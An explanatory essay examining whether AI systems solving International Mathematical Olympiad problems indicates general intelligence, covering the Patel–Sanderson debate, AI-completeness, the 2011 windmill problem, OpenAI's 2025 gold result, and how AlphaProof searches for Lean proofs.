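# Whether solving olympiad mathematics problems is a sign of general intelligence in AI

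## What was asked, and what the terms mean

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries try to solve six hard problems by writing proofs. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have treated its gold medal as a goal since 2019, and AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026. Some of the interest was in mathematics itself, and the rest came from a suspicion that olympiad problems require so much of what people mean by intelligence that a machine able to solve them could also do most other intellectual work.

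In October 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put that suspicion to Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos. In *Grant Sanderson (3Blue1Brown)*, Patel asked whether an AI that could win IMO gold would be "just AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Sanderson objected to the term, saying that ten people asked to define it would give ten slightly different answers. When he pressed the point, Patel settled on an AI good enough at enough things to take over a substantial fraction of human jobs, and mentioned podcasters and video animators, their own occupations. Sanderson was not persuaded, and compared a gold medal to mastery of Go or chess.

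Other definitions are stricter. That same month, introducing a public discussion with the mathematician Terence Tao, OpenAI (2023) defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a second interview from June 2026, Patel remembered having asked Sanderson whether a medal-winning AI would be able to do anything any human can do, which is stronger than his original question. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that nothing will ever be general in the fullest sense, because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

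The answer can depend on the definition. Under the 2026 wording, the answer is "no" if a medal-winning AI fails at even one everyday task. One such failure doesn't settle the question under the 2023 wording, because an AI may fail at many things and still be able to do a large share of paid work. Patel never said how large a fraction counts as substantial, but his 2023 definition at least describes something people can look for.

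### The contest

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Under the competition's *Regulations* (2025), contestants may bring only writing and drawing instruments, so they work without books, calculators or computers. The problems come from algebra, geometry, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) and number theory (the study of whole numbers). Participating countries propose problems, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders chooses the six. Proposals should be new to mathematics competitions, which keeps contestants from reciting memorised solutions, though a problem may still resemble an old one.

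Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a total of 42. Full marks require a complete and correct proof, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, and partial progress can earn partial credit. The host country provides markers, called coordinators, who come from all over the world. The coordinators and the leaders of the contestant's team assess each script independently, using a scheme the jury has approved, then agree on a score.

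The score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the papers. At most about half of the contestants receive a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold, or some fifty students in a field of six hundred. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, observed that solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, while in other years five are needed. A perfect score of 42 is much rarer, and in some years nobody gets one. Results also depend on luck in the mix of topics. The six problems cover four areas, so some areas get two problems, and Sanderson remarked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that it is a toss-up which ones. This affects a machine that is strong in one area and weak in another much more than a student with even abilities.

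The fifth problem of the 1987 olympiad, reprinted in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020), shows what these problems are like. Contestants had to prove that, for any whole number n of at least 3, one can place n points in the plane so that the distance between any two is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers), no three lie on a line, and any three form a triangle with a rational area. The key idea is to put the points on a parabola, at (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on up to (n, n²). The distance between the points for a and b is then |a − b| × √(1 + (a + b)²). The number under the root lies strictly between two consecutive squares, so the root is irrational, and so is the distance. A straight line never meets a parabola three times, so any three of the points form a triangle. Because the corners have whole-number coordinates, its area is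 a whole number or half of one. The hard part is thinking of the parabola, which the question does not mention, and the rest is routine.

### How the olympiad became a goal for AI

In September 2019 Leonardo de Moura announced a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the IMO (*IMO Grand Challenge*, 2019). Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research was a founder of the challenge, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who won gold in 1987, was on the team. De Moura made the announcement on a forum for users of Lean, which he had launched at Microsoft. Lean is a language for writing formal proofs, together with a program that checks them. A formal proof gives every step in a computer language, so that a machine can confirm that each one follows from the rules. A natural-language proof is written in ordinary prose and symbols, and a person or another model has to read and judge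 it.

Selsam told Quanta Magazine that he considered IMO problems the hardest that smart people can learn to solve with some reliability. The magazine wrote that an AI that excelled at the IMO would have matched "an important dimension of human cognition", which is more modest than Patel's later question because it leaves the other dimensions open. De Moura thought Lean would have scored zero in 2020. In a 2021 message that Rute (2021) quoted in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, Selsam nonetheless hoped to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s", after the image-recognition benchmark that had guided much AI research in the previous decade.

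The proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge were harder than the human contest's in some ways and easier in others. The AI would receive each problem in Lean and return a Lean proof that the checker could verify within ten minutes. It would have the same time limit as human contestants, with no partial credit and no internet access, and its makers would have to publish the code before the contest. The organisers chose the Lean format to avoid arguments about scoring. This format also meant that the AI would not have to read a problem in English and translate it into precise mathematics.

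The AIMO Prize, which is independent of the Grand Challenge, later offered $5 million for the first AI model to reach gold standard in an approved competition. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) described the IMO as a widely recognised grand challenge in machine learning. The insistence on Lean had ended by July 2025, when OpenAI announced a gold-level score. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei stressed that the model had read the official problem statements and written its proofs in natural language.

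### Some terms from machine learning

A specialised prover is an AI system that finds proofs and does little else. A general-purpose model is a language model trained for many kinds of task, including mathematics. Language models produce text a piece at a time, and their basic training is predicting the next word in an enormous body of existing text. In the 2023 discussion, one of the OpenAI researchers said the company could forecast how accurate those predictions would become, but understood much less about what the resulting model would be able to do.

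Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it gives its answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the model can build on partial results it has already written down. Patel named chain of thought in his 2023 question as one of the things IMO gold would require.

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score, or reward, more likely. A reward is verifiable when an automatic check supplies it, for instance by comparing an answer with a known number or running Lean on a formal proof. Olympiad proofs in ordinary prose have no such simple check, and Wei's announcement described them as hard to verify. Any test that a computer can mark can also supply rewards, which is why Patel remarked in 2026 that there is no fundamental difference between a benchmark and a training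 environment.

Lean checks proofs very reliably, but writing them in a form it accepts is laborious. Polu, Han and Sutskever, who worked on formal olympiad problems at OpenAI in 2022, compared what a formal system accepts to assembly code, the low-level instructions for a processor, which people find hard to write. Users therefore write tactics, higher-level commands that search for the detailed steps. Even with tactics, getting started is slow. Tao, a Fields Medalist, told the OpenAI audience that he had recently taken up one of these languages and needed about an hour to prove a first theorem on the level of "one equals one".

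### Where "AGI-complete" comes from

A task is AGI-complete if only a system with general intelligence could do it, so doing it shows that the other tasks that need general intelligence are within reach. The term is a variant of *AI-complete*, which, according to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes problems that nobody could solve without first solving the whole problem of human-level intelligence. Examples include seeing or understanding language as well as a person does. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) credits *AI-complete* to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s.

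The word was modeled on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding a solution may take very long. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Problem A reduces to problem B if a computer can quickly translate any case of A into a case of B whose answer gives the answer to A.

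Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into five time slots so that no student has two at once. This can be translated into a problem about colouring dots. Each exam is a dot, each time slot is a colour, and two dots are joined if some student takes both exams. A timetable exists exactly when the dots can be coloured with five colours so that no joined pair matches, so a fast program for colouring dots would also be a fast program for exam timetables. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

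Showing that olympiad problems are AGI-complete in this strict sense would require translating all other human work into olympiad problems. Even if a general intelligence could solve olympiad problems, it wouldn't follow that a system that solves them is generally intelligent. Hospital managers can add up a bill, but that skill doesn't show that someone can run a hospital.

Several researchers have tried to make the analogy exact. Shahaf and Amir's *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a human. Yampolskiy imagined a "human oracle", a function that takes and returns text and can compute anything that any human mind can. He called a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve can be converted into it in polynomial time. His first example was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for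 a person in conversation. Converting another problem into the Turing test is almost trivial, because a conversation can contain any question, including the other problem. Yampolskiy argued that chess does not meet the definition, because a position on an ordinary board can hold only a limited amount of information.

Olympiad problems seem to fail too, though for a different reason. Nobody has produced a reduction from human work in general to olympiad problems, and it is hard to see how one would begin. Any problem whose solutions a machine can check quickly can be restated as a search for a proof, because finding a formal proof of limited length is NP-complete. But to restate the job of cutting an interview so that viewers keep watching, somebody would first have to define in symbols what holds a viewer's attention and supply the facts about viewers, and by then most of the editor's work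 would be done. The resulting theorem would also be huge and unwieldy, unlike olympiad problems, which a jury chooses because a gifted teenager can solve them in a few hours with school mathematics.

A 1992 encyclopedia entry that Yampolskiy cites lists "problem solving" as AI-complete because every area of AI can be described as a set of problems. In that sense, problem solving means the whole field of AI and has little to do with the six problems of a school contest. People generally use the term even more loosely, to convey how difficult a problem seems, according to LessWrong's *AI-complete*. The LessWrong entry also gives machine translation as a common example, which language models now do routinely.

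### Three claims inside one question

A task might need general intelligence even if there is no method for converting other tasks into it, so the lack of a reduction does not settle Patel's question. But it does mean that the case for "yes" has to rest on something other than the analogy with NP-completeness. People who answer "yes" may mean quite different things.

The strongest version of the claim is that solving olympiad problems requires general intelligence. This covers every possible solver, so a single machine that wins gold and can do little else would refute it. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (2023) made a similar claim before Patel's interview, saying that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, there would be nothing else fundamental at which people were still better. A reader replied that machines have often acquired skills without general intelligence,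 even when those skills seem to require a lot of it in humans.

A weaker claim is that a medal is evidence of general ability, meaning that it makes general ability more probable without guaranteeing it. This is true if an AI is more likely to win a medal when general ability exists or is near than when it is far off, and how much more likely determines how strong the evidence is. A medal won by a narrow system does not refute the claim, though it should make the next medal won by a similar system weaker evidence. Christiano took this position in 2022, when he wrote that success at the IMO would be "significant direct evidence" that powerful AI would come sooner. His statement was about timing, and a medal can be a reason to expect general AI sooner even if the system that won it is not general.

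Another claim is that the training methods that produce an olympiad solver will produce general intelligence if developers keep applying them. This could be true even if the winning system is as narrow as a chess program. Wei told Scientific American that the team had used general-purpose methods on hard problems in the hope that these methods would carry over to fields beyond mathematics, and his colleague Sheryl Hsu added that everything in the project had to be useful for building AGI. They were describing their aims, and only results outside mathematics could show whether the methods carry over.

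How a system wins therefore matters as much as whether it wins. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked Tao what a language model that could solve any IMO problem might still lack. Tao replied, in part, that it might be more useful to know how the system came to solve them, whether through a new architecture or just ten times more training. A win by a specialised prover with a purpose-built geometry engine would count against the requirement claim and offer little support for the claim about training. A win by a general-purpose model, using the same methods its makers used for everything else, would be consistent with the requirement claim and make the other two claims more plausible.

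## The view that olympiad problems demand general reasoning

When Sanderson compared an olympiad gold medal to mastery of chess or Go, Patel asked why he should be less amazed by it, and gave reasons for his own amazement. He later changed his mind, but in 2023 his case came to four premises:

1. The solver has to find the right abstraction, a way of thinking about the problem that is evident neither in the problem itself nor in any other.
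2. The solver has to see that the situation is "isomorphic" to a completely different one, meaning that the two share an underlying structure.
3. The solver has to carry the idea through a long chain of reasoning, perhaps fifty steps, and put it all together in one proof.
4. This skill is "upstream of a lot of valuable tasks", so other work draws on it.

If all four premises are true, an AI that can win gold should be able to do much of that other work, or be close to it. Sanderson accepted the premise about creativity, agreeing that these problems take lateral thinking and that nobody can solve them just by working forward from the definitions. He doubted the fourth premise. He thought other things were keeping AI from taking over jobs, such as the need to make connections over long periods, build relationships and understand another person's point of view.

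### The windmill problem

Patel said he had seen some olympiad problems on Sanderson's YouTube channel, 3Blue1Brown. The channel had presented the second problem of the 2011 olympiad, which Sanderson and Verma (2019) called an unusually pure puzzle in *The unexpectedly hard windmill question (2011 IMO, Q2)*. The problem requires almost no knowledge, so nearly all of the difficulty lies in finding the right way to look at it.

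One olympiad problem concerns a finite set of at least two points in the plane, with no three on a line. A line through one of the points, the pivot, turns clockwise about it until it meets another point of the set. That point becomes the new pivot, the line keeps turning clockwise, and this process, called a "windmill", continues forever. Contestants had to show that one can choose the first pivot and the first line so that the windmill uses every point as a pivot infinitely many times.

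The choice of starting line matters. Suppose three of the points form a triangle and a fourth lies inside it. A line that starts at a corner without crossing the triangle will go around the three corners forever without reaching the inner point, while a line that starts through the inner point visits all four. With a large set, a solver might worry that a line could start deep among the points, drift to the outside and get stuck there.

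The solution in the IMO 2011 problem selection committee's *IMO 2011 shortlist* (2011) gives the line a direction, so that it has a left side and a right side, and counts the points on each. If the number of points is odd, say 2n + 1, then each point has a line through it that leaves n of the others on each side. Any line through the point that misses all the others has n + r points on its left, for some r. Turning the line 180° about the point swaps left and right, which leaves n − r points on its left. The count changes by one at a time during the turn, so at some moment it is exactly n. The windmill should start from the line at that moment.

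As the windmill turns, the number of points on each side stays the same. Suppose the arrow points up the page and the pivot is T. The upper half of the line sweeps right, so if it meets a point U, then U was on the right. The line then turns about U, and its lower half, where T was, swings left and leaves T on the right. The right side has lost U and gained T, so its total is unchanged. The same happens on the left when the lower half of the line meets a point.

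After a half-turn, the line is parallel to its starting position, with the arrow reversed, and still has n points on each side. Only one line in that direction can pass through a point of the set and leave equal numbers on both sides, because sliding it to another point would make the numbers unequal. So the line must be back where it started, with left and right exchanged. Every point except the starting pivot has changed sides, which can happen only if the line met it, and any point the line meets becomes a pivot. Every point is therefore a pivot during each half-turn, and the windmill keeps turning forever.

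If the number of points is even, the line starts with one more point on one side than on the other. After a half-turn, it passes through a different point. The starting and ending points have both been pivots, and all the other points have changed sides.

Once someone thinks of counting the points on each side of the line, the rest of the solution takes only a few lines of writing. But the problem describes a turning line and a sequence of pivots, and mentions neither sides nor counting. Sanderson and Verma asked why anyone would think of this idea among so many others. They advised making a vague idea exact, preferably with numbers. Someone who follows that advice may notice that lines starting "in the middle" seem to stay there, but still has to work out what to count.

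This fits the first two premises well. A question about a moving line becomes a question about two groups of fixed size that swap members one at a time. Patel exaggerated, though, when he said the abstraction is not evident in any other problem. The number in each group is an invariant, a quantity that stays the same while other things change, and Sanderson and Verma called invariants a ubiquitous theme in mathematics and physics. An experienced contestant may well look for one, but would still have to work out which quantity to try.

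In 2011, only 22 of the 563 contestants got full marks on the windmill, compared with 170 on the fifth problem, which was supposed to be about as difficult. Only six got full marks on the sixth problem, and five of them did not get full marks on the windmill.

Tao (2011), in *Minipolymath3 project*, invited anyone to work on the problem together in the comments of a blog, which also record how people looked for the solution. Some participants misread the question at first, imagining a half-line that sweeps around like the hand of a clock. Others tried standard methods, such as joining the points into a network and looking for a circuit, peeling away the outer points in layers, or adding one point at a time. After 27 minutes, someone observed that a line can always split the points into two nearly equal groups. Another participant agreed and asked how this could help. After 47 minutes, a participant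 noticed that the number of points on each side seemed to stay constant. Someone posted the half-turn argument after 74 minutes. Five minutes later, the participant who had asked how halving could help posted the same solution without having seen the first.

*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) sorted the 174 comments from this session by their main activity. A third gave examples or counterexamples and a fifth made conjectures, while only 14% dealt with proof strategies and 10% with new concepts. So Patel was right that much of the work is finding a way to see the problem, but the apparent leap in the finished solution came from several smaller observations, which people reached partly by playing with examples.

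### The OpenAI team's version

Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, who built the OpenAI model that reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, made a related case. They did not say that their model was AGI. They saw the result as progress in general reasoning, and part of their evidence was the length of the problems. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei gave rough times that top human solvers need for one problem on a series of tests:

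| Test | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 0.1 |
| MATH, a set of harder school problems | 1 |
| AIME, an American contest for high-school students | 10 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 100 |

In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei pointed to the same progression when asked how a gold medal could help lead to AGI. He said that AI can take on longer tasks as it improves, and that mathematics shows this clearly. The olympiad figure is close to the 90 minutes per problem that the contest allows, so it is only a rough guide to how long a solution takes, but it gives some support to Patel's premise about long chains of reasoning. The windmill problem does little to support that premise because its proof fits on a page, but Wei said that some of the model's 2025 solutions ran to five or ten pages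 without mistakes.

However, a model that can reason on paper for hours may still be unable to do other kinds of tasks, such as a short laboratory experiment. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interviewer asked whether the Physics Olympiad would be harder for these models. Wei said it definitely would, because he thought it had an experimental section, and Hsu added that they would need to solve robotics first.

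The team also argued that olympiad proofs are hard to grade. Much of the earlier reinforcement learning had relied on answers that a computer could check. Every AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Olympiad proofs, Brown wrote in a thread quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, are pages long and take experts hours to grade. Hsu told Scientific American that the tasks people want help with are more like writing proofs in this respect. An answer may be mostly correct with some errors, or correct but badly written. If a model can learn from judgements of such answers, developers can train it on many tasks that have no answer key.

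Their other argument was about methods. Brown had worked on an AI for poker, and he and Wei had both worked on one for the strategy game Diplomacy, projects that took years. Brown told Sequoia Capital that building another system for a single task did not seem the best use of their time when AI was advancing so fast. The team instead used general techniques for thinking longer, learning hard-to-grade tasks and running several lines of work in parallel, all of which OpenAI had used or planned to use in other systems. They avoided Lean for the same reason. Wei explained that people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalise.

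Patel had argued from what the problems require, while the OpenAI team argued mainly from how its model had learned to solve them, which is better evidence of how general the model's abilities are.

The team also acknowledged the limits of the result. Wei noted that a research breakthrough may take a mathematician about 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem. He thought at the time that solving the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that mathematicians across whole fields have worked on for lifetimes, was still "very far away".

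Another of Wei's remarks fits Patel's argument less well. He said the models were better at problems that need many smaller steps than at the leaps of insight that combinatorics problems often require. The windmill problem requires such a leap. By Wei's account, models of the kind that won gold were weaker at finding an unexpected idea, the ability that had impressed Patel most, than at working through a long argument.

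### From people to machines

Patel's argument is strongest when the solver is a person. Nat McAleese, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, estimated that about 20 of the 17 million American students in grades 9 to 12 are at gold-medal level. If one of those 20 applied for a demanding job in another field, an employer could reasonably expect them to learn it quickly. But much of that confidence comes from knowing that the applicant is a person, who could hold a conversation, plan a day and notice when a friend was upset long before they saw an olympiad problem. The medal is evidence about one ability, and an employer couldn't assume that a machine at the same level had the others.

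Even in people, olympiad skill does not lead directly to other valuable work. Kevin Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge as an undergraduate with a gold medal and being in no position to help the research mathematicians there. In the 2023 interview, Sanderson suggested that pure mathematicians should spend some of their time working with other departments. Some mathematicians he had mentioned this to doubted that they would be much use. Sanderson worried that it was elitist to assume that mathematicians' abilities carry over better than other people's, but part of him still felt that there was something general about mathematics.

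The mathematician Daniel Litt listed obstacles that he thought kept AI from doing high-quality research on its own, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI out of other jobs. An olympiad tests few of these. Its problems are fully stated, each has a definite standard of success, and a paper lasts only four and a half hours. Mathematical insight may be useful in many jobs, but a lack of it may not be what keeps AI from doing them.

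The larger difficulty is that all four premises could be true of people without being strong evidence about machines. Patel needs a fifth premise, that any system able to solve these problems must use the same general abilities as a person. Without it, the claim that people need general thinking to solve the problems does not imply that every system that solves them has it.

There are good reasons to doubt the fifth premise. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* pointed out that AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built specifically for mathematics, had already improved on earlier olympiad results.

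General-purpose models can also solve problems differently from people. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives an example from the first problem of the 2025 olympiad, which involves covering a triangular array of points with lines. For all but the smallest triangles, one of the lines must run along a side. A person can see, and explain in a sentence, that removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models from OpenAI and Google took paragraphs of algebra to show this. Epoch AI suspected that they had no spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to work around the lack of it. Their proofs were still valid and earned the marks, so someone who knew only the score might credit the models with spatial intuition that they may not have.

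The 2025 contest also shows that an AI can win gold without doing everything in Patel's first three premises. Epoch AI had earlier said that hard olympiad problems require abstraction, creativity and depth (the number of steps in a solution), which is close to Patel's own description. But it judged that the five problems the models solved could mostly be solved if you "just do what's obvious". In the third problem, for example, a condition holds for every pair of positive whole numbers, so a natural approach is to try different values, and trying primes soon reveals the structure. The sixth problem required a great deal of all three qualities, and neither model solved it.

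Patel could weaken the fifth premise and claim only that the easiest way to solve new problems from four areas of mathematics is to build something fairly general, even if a narrow solver is possible in principle. The OpenAI team reports that its model read ordinary prose and learned through techniques not designed for the olympiad, which supports this weaker claim.

But a general technique can produce a specialised model. Andy Jiang raised this objection on a Lean users' forum the day after the announcement, and found it hard to believe that OpenAI had not tuned its model to the contest (Asher and Jiang, 2025). Brown said the work included collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data. His colleague Jerry Tworek said they had done "very little IMO-specific work". Both statements can be true, since a model can be trained on a lot of mathematics with little of it aimed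 at the olympiad. Such a model might be general within mathematics but much less so outside it.

An interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked the team whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei again described the methods as general and hoped to use them elsewhere. Patel, by contrast, had expected the medal itself to show that the AI could do other work.

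### Whether proofs are hard to grade

The OpenAI team's argument also depends on olympiad proofs resembling the many real tasks that have no answer key. The commenter who had brought up AlphaProof objected that proofs are poor examples of hard-to-verify work, because a computer can in principle check any correct proof once it is translated into a formal language. Training might therefore have taught the model something like an internal proof checker, which would be little help in fields where work can't be checked this way. The commenter was more interested in how AI agents behave in real-world conditions, and thought success with proofs was no evidence about that.

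Another commenter replied that Brown probably meant only that proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers or programs that come with tests. That would make his statement reasonable, even if "hours to grade" was an exaggeration. A further reply was that the team's case is stronger if it made little use of formal checking during training, because the model would then have had to learn from less exact judgements, even though an exact check was possible in principle.

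Hsu told Scientific American that proof-based mathematics "isn't trivial to evaluate", but Wei called mathematics "fairly objective" and said that it is easier to reach consensus on a proof than on a poem. This was one reason he considered mathematics a good proving ground. Epoch AI also treated natural-language proofs as an intermediate case, because computers cannot check them automatically as they stand, but people have well-developed criteria for what makes a proof valid.

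Much of this dispute arises because "hard to grade" can mean either that checking takes expertise and time or that experts disagree. Olympiad proofs are hard to grade only in the first sense. Brown, who studied mathematics at university, said he could not follow the model's proofs, so OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark each one, and they agreed on every proof. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that AI can learn to meet a demanding standard that experts share, and many kinds of technical work have such standards. Patel's own examples were podcasters and video animators, whose work is much harder to judge against a shared standard, because two experienced editors can disagree about what to cut from the same interview.

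## The view that searching for proofs is like playing Go

Sanderson compared winning an olympiad gold medal to mastering Go or chess, but he did not mean to belittle olympiad problems. He told Patel that, from what he had heard from serious chess players, strong moves look creative, and that he expected to be very impressed when an AI solved olympiad problems. But AI had mastered those games without taking over many jobs, and he thought the same would be true of olympiad mathematics. He expected a gold medal to be a historic moment, but much more like the victories at chess and Go than like the Industrial Revolution.

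Sanderson also guessed how an AI would get there. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had learned partly by playing against itself. Mathematics allows something similar because a program can generate its own training data by writing a great many proofs in Lean, checking which are valid and training on the results, perhaps alongside versions in English. He imagined that such a system might write proofs whose every step a reader can follow without seeing why anyone would have thought of them. It would be a more helpful tool, in the way that the mathematics software Mathematica is, but the obstacles to replacing jobs would remain, including the short context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once).

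Patel objected that a chess program can narrow down the possibilities by searching, and nobody has to consider the game's larger structure, whereas an olympiad solver needs a new abstraction. Sanderson suggested asking people who know Go well. Tree search follows each possible move, each reply to it and so on, and the number of branches grows rapidly. A Go board has 361 points, so there are nearly 17 billion ways to play the first four moves. Sanderson argued that nothing could play as well as AlphaGo by tree search alone, and that there had to be "something like a higher level structure" in its understanding of the game.

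If he was right, the need for abstraction does not distinguish the olympiad from Go, so Patel's case must rest on some other difference. Whether there is one depends on what searching for proofs involves.

### Turning a proof into a game

Three years earlier, Polu and Sutskever (2020) of OpenAI had made the same comparison in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, calling Go "a miniature formal system". In both Go and formal mathematics, a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded, and a program can generate its own training data. But Polu and Sutskever expected more from mathematics than Sanderson did. They described theorem proving as "reasoning-complete", meaning that it very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, so an advance in proving would be an advance in reasoning more broadly. Because theorem proving resembles Go, they hoped that methods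 developed for the game would also work on this much broader problem.

In Lean, the comparison with Go is exact. The position is the list of goals still to prove and the facts available for proving each one. A move is a proof step, usually a tactic. Lean rejects an illegal move and returns the new position after a legal one. The player wins when no goals are left.

A very small proof shows how this works. The task is to derive "q and p" from "p and q", where p and q are any two statements.

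```
example (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line gives the name h to the known fact "p and q" (the symbol ∧ means "and") and states the goal after the last colon. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p. The second half of h is exactly q, so `exact h.2` closes the first goal, and `exact h.1` closes the other in the same way. A program that did not know this proof would have to find it in a tree of possible moves:

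```
               Given h: p ∧ q.  Goal: q ∧ p
              /             |              \
        exact h        constructor        cases h
       (rejected)           |                |
                    prove BOTH goals    Given p and q.
                      /         \       Goal: q ∧ p
                 Goal: q      Goal: p        |
                    |            |       (continues)
                exact h.2    exact h.1
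                    |            |
                 closed       closed
```

Lean rejects `exact h` because "p and q" is not literally the same statement as "q and p". The tactic `cases h` is legal and breaks the known fact into its two halves, but it doesn't change the goal. These three moves are alternatives, so only one needs to lead to a finished proof. After `constructor`, however, both resulting goals must be closed. Similarly, a Go player needs only one good move but must have an answer to every reply.

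### How the search chooses a move

In an olympiad problem the tree is far too large to explore in full. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, dealt with the same problem in those games by combining tree search with a neural network. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, which indicates how promising it looks, and gives the position a value, which estimates how well the game will go from there.

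The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and goes down the tree one move at a time until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program uses the estimate to update its records for every move along the path. At each position s on the way down, the program takes the move a for which this score is highest:

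Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached after making move a from s, here on a scale from 0 to 1.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gives to the move before any search.
- N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen a move from s.
- N(s,a) is the number of those times on which it chose a.
- c is a number that sets how much weight the second term has.

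The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly, but its value for a move shrinks as the search tries that move more often.

Suppose there are three moves, c is 1, and the search has passed through the position 36 times, so that √N(s) is 6.

| Move | P | N(s,a) | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 29 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 6 / 30 = 0.10 | 0.70 |
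| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 6 / 6 = 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 6 / 3 = 0.40 | 0.60 |

Move A has the best average, but the program tries B next because five tries are not much evidence about a move that the network rated fairly promising. Suppose this try goes badly and returns a value of 0. B's average drops to 0.42 and its second term to 0.26, for a score of 0.68. A still scores 0.70, so the next simulation goes back to A. The search therefore spends most of its time on good moves while still testing others that might be better.

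### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this kind of search to find proofs in Lean. It dates from 2024, before general-purpose models reached gold, but no other olympiad system came as close to what Sanderson had imagined. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes how it worked.

The network first learned to predict text from a large collection of computer code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library. Every game of Go begins with an empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position, so the team next had to supply problems for the network to practise on. People had translated far too few problems into Lean, so the team trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to do it. This model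 turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. Mistakes did little harm because a bad translation is still a statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

During reinforcement learning, a program called the matchmaker handed out these statements and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It gave priority to new statements and to those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. It also allowed more search after failures. When Lean confirmed a proof or disproof, the network trained on its steps. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips for 20 days.

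AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it applied, which rewarded short proofs. When a goal split into parts, only the longest branch counted. The small proof above has three tactics, but AlphaProof would score it −2 instead of −3, because its longest branch is `constructor` and one step after it. If ten steps remained after a split, AlphaProof would lose nine points if they were divided nine and one, but only five if they were divided evenly. This encouraged it to break problems into parts of similar difficulty.

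AlphaProof converted the estimated number of remaining steps into a Q between 0 and 1 for the selection formula, with higher values for shorter proofs. At a split, it replaced Q with 1 − Q, so the search tended to work on the hardest goal first. This is sensible because if one goal cannot be proved, work on the others is wasted. Unlike AlphaZero in a game, AlphaProof never had to commit to a move. Hubert and colleagues compared proving to "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment", in which the program can keep the whole tree and return to any branch until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

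For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it received the problem. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possibly useful steps in a proof. Promising variants were used as examples for writing more, until there were hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on them and the original problem. The team noted that this resembles the advice of the mathematician George Pólya, who told students to approach a hard problem through related, often easier ones. AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each problem it solved at the 2024 olympiad. Combined with a separate system for geometry, it scored one point below gold.

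Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 258 non-geometry problems from past olympiads. It solved 33% with two minutes of computing per problem on a single chip and 44% with twelve hours. It reached 58% when it also trained on variants of each problem, using an average of 500 TPU-days per problem.

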